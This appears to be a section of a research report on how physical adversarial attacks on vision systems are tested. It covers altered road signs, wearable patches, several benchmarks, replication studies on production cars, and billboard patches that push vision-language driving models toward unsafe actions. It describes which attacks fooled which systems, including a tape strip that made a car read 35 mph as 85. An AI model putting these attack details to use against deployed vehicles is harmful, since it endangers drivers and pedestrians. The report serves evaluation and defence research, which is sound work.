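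Morgulis and colleagues selected signs in two stages before testing them on a production car. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from various angles and ran the photographs through a classifier. They kept the signs that caused an error in more than 90% of the views in which the classifier read the clean sign correctly, about 100 in all. They then chose by hand which of these to print, favouring high scores and a range of visibility.

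About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. If all 100 signs kept from the original 1,500 had been printed and succeeded at that rate, and the 1,400 rejected signs had all failed, the overall rate would be about 3%. The true figure could be higher, since the car might have misread some of the rejected signs. The paper doesn't give the number of signs printed, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Four successes in ten would give a 95% interval of 12% to 74%, and 12 in 30 would give 23% to 59%.

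Selection can be realistic, because a real attacker could also test many signs and print only the best. But then the attack is the whole procedure, so to measure its success rate, researchers would have to repeat the procedure from the beginning several times and count how often the final sign works.

Papers should report example pictures as carefully as success rates. Shrestha and colleagues label their pictures of successful attacks as selected and give the number of successes they chose from. For one figure, they chose three examples from 121 successes among 2,286 images in which the detector had found the clean vehicle, so readers can tell that the pictures show an uncommon result.

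### Attacks that people wear

Each person who wears an attack is a separate test object, with a different body, skin and way of moving. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers on adversarial hats, clothing, patches and glasses. Two papers tested one person each, four tested three, five, five and ten people, and the number in the seventh was unknown. Four of the seven papers gave no details about the people tested, such as age, gender or race.

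Many participants were the researchers themselves or their colleagues. Clothing tests seldom varied the wearer's height or weight, or how the garment sat on the body. Even thousands of frames of one wearer cannot show whether the attack would work on someone else. If an attack hid five out of five people, the true share of people it hides could be as low as 55%, even if those five were a random sample.

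Albert and colleagues focused on papers that had received wide press coverage, so their figures don't represent the whole field. They say these papers matter because activists had approached several of the team about using such attacks to avoid surveillance, and a person who relies on a shirt that worked for one researcher could be in danger if it fails.

None of the seven papers discussed consent or ethics board approval. The researchers may have obtained both, but readers cannot tell what the participants agreed to. One paper mentioned possible harm. Its researchers tested infrared lights pointed at the face and said they had limited the number of volunteers because of the medical risk.

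Albert and colleagues recommend testing more people, with different body shapes and abilities, and including groups that surveillance affects most. They want researchers to describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and journals to require a clear statement of each test's limits. They also point out that researchers may be unable to publish an attack that fails. If so, published success rates are a selected sample even when every paper reports all its own trials.

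### Six recent papers

Six attack papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate these problems. They are a convenience sample and their physical tests vary, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

| Paper | Physical test | Limits on estimating a success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Pictures of printed patches in several scenes | No number of runs or prints, no camera model, no success rates or intervals; control patches only in digital tests |
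| Yan and colleagues, 2026 | 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle | No stated rule for success |
| *The Outline of Deception*, 2025 | A4 prints photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres | Prints much smaller than real signs; light described only as daylight |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Ten passes per scenario in production cars | Ten successes in ten would leave a true rate as low as 74% |
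| *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, 2025 | Six cardboard cut-outs, with a black screen and a random pattern as controls | Patches shown on a screen, so no information about differences between prints |
| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, 2025 | One video per pattern in each of five driving scenarios | No repeat to show how much a second drive would differ |

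The study with cardboard cut-outs has the best controls of the six, because it tested an unoptimised pattern under the same physical conditions as the attack. Yan and colleagues report the clearest trial count. If each of their 20 trials was a new set-up, a perfect score at one position would put the true success rate there at 86% or more. If the 20 were photographs of one set-up, a perfect score would show only that this set-up gives consistent results.

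The summaries of some papers are also more favourable than their results. *The Outline of Deception* reports a success rate of "up to 90%", which is its best result and doesn't indicate the typical rate. Zhu and colleagues write that their patch consistently outperforms earlier attacks in both digital and real-world tests, but in their digital results an older patch lowered one detector's mean average precision slightly further, to 18.55% compared with 19.15% for theirs.

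## Shared datasets and benchmarks

Two papers that report success rates of 60% and 80% may differ only in their cameras, distances and rules for success. A shared benchmark removes such differences by giving everyone the same test. It must fix the scenes, the clean pictures, the control patches, the confidence threshold and the definition of success. It must also fix what the attacker may do, such as the maximum patch size and whether the attacker can optimise the patch on the victim model.

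A benchmark should vary distance, angle and light in the same way for every entry. Researchers who compare attacks also need to swap the patch and keep the model, while those who compare models need to do the opposite, and not every benchmark allows both.

### APRICOT and its printed patches

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. The patches are appearing attacks, meant to make a detector report an object that is not there. There are ten target objects, including an apple, a person and a suitcase. For each object, the researchers optimised a round and a square patch against each of three detectors. They printed the patches 10 inches (25 cm) wide on matte card.

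Twenty volunteers photographed the cards with their phones, indoors and outdoors. Each volunteer received three patches, so apparently only one person photographed each patch. A difference in results between two patches may therefore come from the phones or the places.

To test a new detector, a researcher runs it on the photographs and counts fooling events, which are boxes with a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. The IoU threshold is low because some patches produce many small boxes. The researcher excludes boxes more than twice as large as the patch, because these may mark a real object behind the patch, such as a bench.

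The table gives the share of white-box tests in which the detector reported the object the attacker wanted. "Small" patches fill less than 10% of the picture.

| Detector | Digital, all sizes | Photographs, all sizes | Digital, small only | Photographs, small only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Across all patch sizes, the results suggest a large digital-to-physical gap, but the patches generally filled about 2% of a photograph, compared with 5 to 25% of a digital test image. Among small patches, the gap almost disappears for two detectors and reverses for Faster R-CNN.

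A large gap remains if any label counts. For small patches, the rates were 80%, 53% and 61% in digital tests and 41%, 14% and 27% in photographs. Patch size may also explain part of this gap, because even the small digital patches were larger than most of the photographed ones.

These rates for any label also lack a control, because the volunteers photographed only optimised patches. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so a plain colourful card might have caused some of the same errors.

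Researchers cannot use APRICOT to test a new patch, because each photograph already contains an old one, and pasting a new patch over it would make the test digital. They can test a new model or defence on the photographs as they are. However, the patches target three detectors from 2019 or earlier, so on any other model they test only resistance to transfer attacks. A model that resists all 60 patches might still fail against a patch made for it.

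Defences can also do well for the wrong reason. Braunegg and colleagues trained a patch detector on other photographs with adversarial patches pasted into them. It reached an average precision of 94.3% on APRICOT at an IoU of 0.5. A detector trained on patches of random noise reached 93.6%, so bright colours and a simple outline were probably enough to reveal most of the patches. They warn that an attacker could evade such a defence with colours and textures closer to those of natural scenes.

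### REAP and its rendered road signs

A benchmark can accept new patches if software adds them to the pictures. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, prepared 14,651 real road signs in 8,433 street photographs for this purpose. For each sign, they stored the information needed to match a patch to its position and lighting. The software adds a patch as follows:

1. It adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the sign.
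2. It tilts and resizes the patch, using four reference points on the sign. Triangular signs provide only three points, so their perspective is less exact.
3. It pastes the patch over the sign.

The first step uses the formula

new pixel value = α × old pixel value + β

where β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. Suppose these percentiles are 0.5 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, so white on the patch becomes 0.5 and black becomes 0.1. An ordinary pasted patch would stay bright white even on a sign in shade.

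The method uses only one α and one β for each sign, so it cannot reproduce a shadow across half of a sign. It also has no separate step for the printer's limited colours or for motion blur.

Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a real sign with and without a printed patch. They rendered the patch onto the clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The position error at the patch's corners was about a third lower than with simple moving and resizing. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check measured how closely the images matched, whereas the check of AdvScene compared attack success on photographs and renderings.

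In the REAP benchmark, the attacker gets five pictures of each type of sign and uses them to make one patch for all signs of that type. The patch is then tested on the remaining pictures. A full test of one detector takes about five hours on a single graphics card.

The REAP benchmark has two versions. REAP covers 100 types of sign, and REAP-S sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size and gives the attacker 50 pictures per group. Before August 2023, REAP-S was called REAP, so anyone citing a REAP result needs to specify which version it comes from.

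Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors on REAP-S and on a simpler digital test, which placed a drawing of a sign on random backgrounds. An attack succeeded if the detector found the clean sign but missed or misread the patched one. Each cell gives the success rate on REAP-S, then on the simpler test.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10 × 10 inches) | 39% / 73% | 39% / 89% | 28% / 57% |
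| Medium (10 × 20 inches) | 56% / 88% | 53% / 91% | 38% / 73% |
| Large (two of 10 × 20 inches) | 82% / 100% | 86% / 100% | 84% / 96% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most images. On REAP-S, the small patch failed on most images against all three detectors, but the medium patch did so only against DINO. The large patch succeeded on more than 80% of signs. It would cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign, and the researchers say it is close in size to patches in earlier sign attacks, so their results don't contradict the high success rates in those papers. Because the main results include no unoptimised patch, they also don't show how much of the effect comes from the pattern and how much from covering a third of the sign.

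The simpler test overstated attack success by 13 to 50 percentage points. It also did not reliably show which types of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting explains part of the difference, because leaving out the lighting step on REAP-S raised success by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Both tests are digital, so an attack's measured digital-to-physical gap can depend heavily on which digital test researchers choose.

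REAP can also test defences. Hingun and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to a model's training data. On REAP-S, this cut the small patch's success to 5% on Faster R-CNN, 13% on YOLOF and 0.1% on DINO. The large patch still succeeded on 54% of signs with Faster R-CNN and 64% with YOLOF. Their suggestion that this defence may be sufficient is therefore better supported for small patches than for large ones.

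### PADetBench and its simulated scenes

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, simulated the whole scene in CARLA. The benchmark covers 23 attacks on cars, people and traffic signs, and 48 detectors. Its main test uses 7,200 pictures per attack:

3 objects × 10 weather conditions × 2 camera elevations × 8 directions × 5 distances × 3 places = 7,200

Every pattern appears in the same set of views. Lian and colleagues also rendered these views with clean objects and with random noise on the objects.

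The paper reports 8,256 evaluations, each of one detector on one set of pictures. This total is 24 sets times 48 detectors times seven tests (a main test and six smaller ones that vary particular conditions), plus four sets of traffic signs tested on all 48 detectors. It counts the combinations tried, not repetitions of a result.

Their success rate is

ASR = 1 − recall with the attack / recall without it

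The rate is negative if the pattern makes objects easier to find, which happened in some of the tests on people.

Researchers add a new attack by importing the finished pattern into CARLA, and add new detectors through MMDetection, a software library. The benchmark does not optimise the pattern again for each detector, so most of its results are for transfer attacks. A pattern may rank low because it transfers poorly, even if it works well on the model it was made for.

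ACTIVE, a camouflage pattern for cars, did best in the car tests, with success rates above 70% against some detectors. Other car attacks stayed below 20%. EfficientNet, the YOLO detectors, RTMDet and DDQ were the hardest to fool. Most attacks on person detectors also had success rates below 20%. AdvTexture, a clothing pattern, was the strongest attack on person detectors, with a median success rate of 7% across detectors. Lian and colleagues suggest that the car patterns did better because their designers optimised them for three-dimensional scenes, whereas most attacks on person detectors use flat patches.

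The random-noise pictures are a useful control. In one of the smaller tests, with 100 camera views around the car, Faster R-CNN detected 85% of clean cars, 45% of cars covered in noise and 35% of cars with ACTIVE. The formula gives success rates of 47% for noise and 59% for ACTIVE, a net success of only 12 points. Six of the eight attacks lowered recall less than noise did.

Many attacks were also less effective than their original papers had reported. To find out why, Lian and colleagues removed bad weather, darkness and long distances from the tests, and the results came close to the published ones. Under these easier conditions, YOLOv7 scored 93 on clean cars and 41 on cars with ACTIVE, compared with 93 and 42 in the original paper. They conclude that earlier tests covered too few conditions.

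That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. YOLOv7 still found 97% of the cars with ACTIVE in the 100 views around the car, a test meant to isolate the effect of camera position. The version of YOLOv7, the distances or the scoring method may also have differed.

In PADetBench, Lian and colleagues tested three published traffic-sign patterns, including RP2 and ShapeShifter, and no detector's recall fell by more than 7.4 points. RP2 and ShapeShifter had hidden the stop sign far more often in the simulated drives in *SoK*. The inventors designed the patterns for older detectors, so the small effect in PADetBench probably reflects poor transfer to the newer ones.

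To support PADetBench's realism, Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick out the simulated pictures from a set in which all are simulated. This quiz does not show whether PADetBench predicts results with real prints, because pictures that look convincing to people can still affect a detector differently from photographs.

Lian and colleagues also mention *CARLA-GEAR* (2022), a tool that uses CARLA to generate test data for vision models. They argue that neither this tool nor REAP provides a comprehensive benchmark for physical attacks on detectors.

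### A single score for an attack

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey by Wei and colleagues, originally described three competing aims for an attack: effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness. A later version adds practicability, aesthetics and economics, and combines all six into a score called hiPAA, the "hexagonal indicator". Researchers can use this score to compare attacks, but it does not include a common set of test pictures.

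The simplest way to combine such ratings is a weighted sum, in which the tester multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. The ratings and both sets of weights below are invented. The second set gives 40% to effectiveness, 20% to robustness and 10% to each of the other four.

| Rating or score | Bold patch | Faint patch | No patch at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
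| Robustness | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Stealthiness | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Aesthetics | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Practicability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Economics | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Score with equal weights** | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Score with the second set** | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The faint patch ranks higher with one set of weights and the bold patch with the other, so the ranking depends on what the person choosing the weights considers important. With equal weights, leaving the sign alone scores as well as the faint patch, because low cost and perfect stealth make up for having no effect. Multiplying the ratings would avoid this particular problem, since a zero for effectiveness would make the score zero.

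The total also doesn't show where the ratings came from. One attack's effectiveness rating may come from a digital test and another's from a drive-by test, and naturalness ratings depend on the survey question. The six ratings, reported with their test conditions and survey questions, are more useful to readers than the total.

### Comparing the benchmarks

| Benchmark | Contents | New patch | New model | Evidence from real prints |
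|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 1,011 photographs of 60 patches | Not possible without new photographs | Runs on the existing photographs | All test pictures show real prints |
| REAP | 14,651 real signs with rendered patches | Software adds it to each sign | Runs on the rendered pictures | 44 photographed pairs, compared by position and pixel values |
| PADetBench | 23 attacks and 48 detectors in CARLA | Researcher imports the finished pattern | Enters through MMDetection | A quiz about appearance, not a test with prints |
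| hiPAA | Six ratings per attack | Somebody has to rate it | No common test pictures to run it on | Depends on the tests behind the ratings |

None of these benchmarks appears to have become a common standard for physical attacks by late 2026. Lian and colleagues reviewed more than forty attacks and found that most of the researchers had not matched test conditions or made fair comparisons. Researchers still design their own physical tests in recent papers, such as *The Outline of Deception* and those by Yan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues.

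Many papers on car camouflage use the same simulator but test their patterns differently. Both PADetBench and Liu et al. use CARLA, but with different camera positions and rules for success, so the same pattern could get very different success rates in the two tests.

These papers are too few to show how often researchers use the benchmarks to test defences or to run digital comparisons. The main obstacle to using the benchmarks for physical attacks is that none of them can test a new print. APRICOT's prints date from 2019, and REAP and PADetBench add patches in software. To report a physical success rate for a new patch, researchers still have to print it, photograph it and choose the test conditions.

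## Repeating published attacks on new models and vehicles

A physical success rate usually comes from the team that invented the attack, which tests it with its own prints, camera and model. A second team that repeats the work may be trying to answer any of three questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. "Artefact" here means the altered sign or printed patch.

| Question | What the second team tests | What a failure can mean |
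|---|---|---|
| Does the same artefact work again? | The original print, with the original model | The first result depended on the place, the weather or luck |
| Does the published method produce a working artefact? | A new patch made from the paper or its code | The description leaves something out, or the attack is fragile |
| Does the attack work on another model or a later version? | An old or new patch, with a different model, camera or car | The attack transfers poorly, but the new model may still have weaknesses of its own |

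None of the studies below fully answers the first question, because no team put another team's print in front of the original model.

### Altered stop signs and detectors

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues had altered to fool classifiers. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

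This tested the third question and did not contradict the original result, which concerned classifiers rather than detectors. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping in the classifier tests had removed most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector places its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern would appear at shifting positions inside them. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 × 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 × 64. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

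That changed within two months, when Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made new stickers for YOLOv2 (*Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, 2017). With the stickers on the sign, YOLOv2 detected it in their video only when the camera was close. Their fuller account, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), supports part of Lu's argument. Their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved from its original position in the picture, so they began moving and rotating the sign at random during the optimisation. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

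| Setting | Poster, YOLOv2 | Stickers, YOLOv2 | Poster, Faster R-CNN | Stickers, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues optimised both patterns on YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN columns show how well the patterns transfer to another model. Each cell is based on only 209 to 249 frames. The Faster R-CNN software also reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%, and the results include no clean sign for comparison, so the patterns may not have caused all of its misses.

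*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) also reports an attack on Faster R-CNN. Lu's group made three patterns that each covered a whole stop sign, tested them digitally, then printed them and drove past them with a real stop sign nearby.

| Pattern | Detected when pasted digitally | Detected when printed | Real sign nearby detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
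| Second | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, much more extreme | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Printing removed most of the effect of the first two patterns. The exact loss is uncertain because the altered signs were 30 inches wide and the real one was 20 inches, which should have made the altered signs easier to find. The third pattern worked mainly in front of trees, where the detector found the altered sign in 17% of frames and the real one in 92%. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 49% of frames and the real one in 62%.

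Lu and colleagues also tried limiting the changes to a small region, as stickers do, and rarely succeeded, even in digital tests. Eykholt's group reported stickers that worked the same month, so one team's failure to build an attack is weak evidence that nobody can build it.

### Rebuilding an attack from its description

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for making patches that fool a traffic-sign classifier. They wrote their own version from the original paper and its public code. Some settings, such as the number and size of optimisation steps, appeared only in the code, which also needed repairs.

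The replication then compared success rates under random digital changes to view and brightness. The original paper reported 77.53%, and the rebuilt version reached 75.37% with the same set of changes. With a different set, the average fell to 54.97%. The method may therefore have fitted its patches too closely to the changes its inventors chose.

Further digital tests support the same conclusion. A change of perspective alone cut the success rate from 70% to 23%. Adding a tilted patch, a colour shift, and more brightness and saturation cut it to 7%.

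Hamon and Junklewitz also printed patches on ordinary A4 paper and stuck them to a real stop sign in a laboratory. A small change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked, while changes in light mattered less. They concluded that they could not establish a reliable process for making working prints in the limited time they had, despite their expertise in the field. This shows how difficult the work was for one team, but they report no physical success rate.

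An attack method's success can also depend on the model its inventors chose. New attacks on sign classifiers are often tested on the same two networks that Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2017. Pavlitska and colleagues ran digital tests on the three traffic-sign networks from their drive-through test and on five general-purpose networks. They did not test the general-purpose networks with printed signs. In the digital tests, the general-purpose networks were usually harder to fool, and two of them, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both kinds of attack.

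Pavlitska and colleagues optimised the attacks separately for each network, so poor transfer cannot explain this difference. But they used the same optimisation settings throughout, and an attacker who tuned them for each network might do better.

### Three attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest repeat test on vehicles in this report. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only hiding attacks on traffic signs that had transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted their inventors.

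They first checked the rebuilt attacks on the models and at the distances that the original papers had used.

| | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the original paper | 63.5% | 60.5% | 98.8% |
| Success rate when rebuilt | 60.5% | 84.5% | 98.7% |

Two rates are close, but the rebuilt SIB was 24 points stronger than the original. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to optimisation settings and the photographs used to make the patches.

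For the car tests, the researchers made each attack twice, once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, which gave 12 altered signs. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not disclose which car was which. Car 1 recognizes only stop signs, car 2 recognizes both kinds, and cars 3 and 4 recognize only speed-limit signs.

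The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect a clean one, and the car drove at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed the clean signs in all three runs. The table shows how many runs with the altered signs were successful attacks.

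| Attack | Optimised on | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

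Of the 30 combinations of attack, source model, sign and car, two always succeeded and 28 always failed, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average transfer rate in the original papers was 51.6% (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE).

The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% doesn't measure how much better cars resist these attacks than research models do, because the two averages measure different things. The 51.6% includes figures such as RP2's 18.9%, which is the share of outdoor frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the stickered sign. The 6.67% is a share of combinations, judged by what each car displayed at the end of a run. An attack that hides a sign in half of all frames could easily fail in every run.

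For any one combination, three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The researchers argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign each time it drives toward it. That argument is reasonable for runs on the same afternoon with the same print, but it doesn't cover a second print or a second patch from the same method.

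FTE's inventors reported success against a production car, but they tested only one unidentified model and made a single attempt per test. The attack failed on four other cars, so the earlier success does not generalise well, though it may have been genuine.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. They counted every car sold by the five brands, including one that they didn't test. A brand may use different cameras and software in different models, so the true share could be much smaller.

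### Whether sign memory explains the failures

The researchers suggest that sign memory, which forces a hiding attack to work throughout the approach, may be a major reason for the low success rate. Memory cannot explain the results on car 1, which showed no sign memory but was not fooled by any of the six altered stop signs. Both successes came on car 2, which did remember stop signs. If memory were the main obstacle, the attacks would have been more likely to succeed on car 1 than on car 2.

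Car 1 may still combine frames over a shorter period, as an ordinary tracker does. The memory test hid the sign for at least 20 seconds, too long to reveal a memory of two or three seconds. But the researchers propose a different kind of memory as the explanation.

Poor transfer fits the results on car 2 better. Changing the source model from YOLOv5 to Faster R-CNN turned three failures into three successes with RP2, and three successes into three failures with SIB. The car, the sign and the memory stayed the same, so the pattern made the difference. But the researchers tested only one pattern for each combination, and a second optimisation on the same source model might have given a different result.

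Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested the rebuilt attacks on six other research detectors, without a car's sign memory. FTE hid the sign in 35.7% of frames on average, compared with 89.8% in its original paper. RP2 hid it in 42.6%, more than its paper reported, and SIB in 38.9%, slightly less than its paper reported. When the researchers applied their formula for sign memory to these results, the average across the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

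They take the similarity between 12.6% and the 6.67% on the cars as support for their explanation. But the 12.6% is based on assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the cars drove at 5 mph. If a car first detects a clean sign at 40 metres, an attack has to hide it for about 18 seconds at 5 mph but for less than 4 seconds at 25 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the others, would hide it for the whole approach 15% of the time at 5 mph and 69% of the time at 25 mph. Slow driving made the test harder for hiding attacks on cars with memory, and the same signs might succeed more often at normal speed.

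Both causes probably contributed. An attack works in fewer frames when it is transferred to an unknown model, and the system's memory then allows it to display the correct result from only a few detections.

Testers could separate the two by using the memory to measure detection. They would show the altered sign to a stationary car for one second from a fixed distance, hide it, and then drive past. If the car still displays the sign, it detected the sign from that distance despite the patch. By repeating this at several distances, they could find where the attack fails without access to the car's software.

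### Older and newer versions of a product

A repeat test on an updated product shows whether an old attack still works after the manufacturer has changed the camera, the software or both. An early example is *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee. McAfee's researchers designed stickers that made their own webcam classifier misread a 35 mph sign. They then tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which used a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip.

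The stickers also worked on the Model X, which displayed 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working, and found that a single 2-inch (approximate) strip of black tape extending the middle bar of the 3 was enough. In another test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph before the driver braked.

According to McAfee, the acceleration seemed possible only with the first version of Tesla's traffic-aware cruise control, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever. Fortune (2020) also reported that the researchers had to repeat a certain sequence of switching on the function and encountering the altered sign. Anyone repeating the test without that sequence could get the false reading but no acceleration.

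The researchers also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear susceptible, though they describe this testing as "very limited". Mobileye had told them that its newer versions handled such cases.

The result suggests an improvement, but not necessarily in resistance to optimised patches. The tape changed the shape of a digit, so a camera that reads digits more accurately would resist it. The vehicle, the camera and the software also differed between the two tests. A stronger comparison would put the same sign in front of the old and new vehicles on the same day. If the sign still fooled the old vehicle, a faded print or different light could not explain why it failed to fool the new one.

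### Vision-language driving models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a driving system built on one can describe a scene and recommend an action. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In the CARLA simulator, they placed patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. They designed the patches to make a model recommend driving on towards a pedestrian or turning towards a barrier.

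Fernandez and colleagues report transfer rates of 73% to 91%. These don't necessarily contradict the results on production cars, because each rate is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model used to make it. A patch that works in 80% of cases on the original model and 64% on another has a transfer rate of 80%, as does a patch that works in 10% and 8% of cases.

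Patches influenced 78.5% to 89.1% of frames on the model they were designed for and 64.7% to 79.4% on the others. They transferred better between the two models whose image-processing parts both derive from CLIP, a widely used model trained on pictures and captions. Manufacturers that build on the same component could therefore share a weakness.

These results are simulated, so they don't show whether a printed billboard would work. The models answer in text, and the researchers used CLIP's text component to convert the answers into a common form for scoring. Anyone repeating the test would need the same prompts and the same rule for deciding which answers count as unsafe. Researchers could begin a physical repeat by recording real posters on a closed road and running the recordings through all three models.

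### What a failed transfer attack shows

A failed transfer attack shows that one pattern did not fool one system under the test conditions. To call the system robust, a tester needs evidence that other patterns would fail too, including patterns optimised for that system.

For example, a tester who tried only FTE on car 2's stop-sign reader would have seen the attack fail in all six runs, even though two other patterns defeated the reader every time. Neither pattern came from the attack with the best published transfer rate, so choosing an attack by that rate would not have helped.

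The same caution applies to defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* reports a physical test in which the defended classifiers read an altered speed-limit sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 without the defence. But the researchers made the patches for other, fixed models and left attacks on the defended network to future work, so the defence may work only against those particular patches.

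A failure is more informative if the tester confirms that the print works. A second camera can film the same runs, and the tester can run the source model on that video. If the sign fools the source model but not the car, the print was good and the problem lies in the transfer or in the car's own processing. If it fools neither, the tester learns nothing about the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the attacks on the original models, but this did not fully confirm that the prints used on the cars worked. The original RP2 attack used YOLOv2, for instance, while the signs for the cars were made using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

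When researchers have access to the model, they can also optimise a new patch directly on it. They usually cannot do this with a closed production system, so they can report only which patterns failed, how many source models they used and how many separate patches they made from each.

### What authors should release

Rebuilding an attack takes time and can produce a different one, as happened with SIB. To let others answer all three questions, authors need to release:

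- the patch file at print resolution, with its physical size and a template for placing it, and if possible a spare print;
- the printer, paper and mounting method;
- working code with every setting, the random starting points, and the exact set of transformations used in the optimisation;
- the photographs used to make the patch, and the weights of the source and victim models;
- the original recordings of clean, control and altered objects at full resolution, with the result of every run, including failures;
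- for a production car, the model year, the software version and the sequence of driver actions.

The recordings are especially useful because other researchers can test new models on them without printing anything. Lu and colleagues could test detectors on the altered stop signs within months because Eykholt's group had put its videos online and supplied full-resolution versions on request.

Publishing the details of an attack on cars already on the road can endanger drivers. Wang, Xie and colleagues informed the manufacturers and agreed not to identify the cars, so others cannot repeat the test on car 2. Researchers in that position could share the car's identity and the patterns that worked privately with independent testers, and publish them once the manufacturer has had time to update the system.
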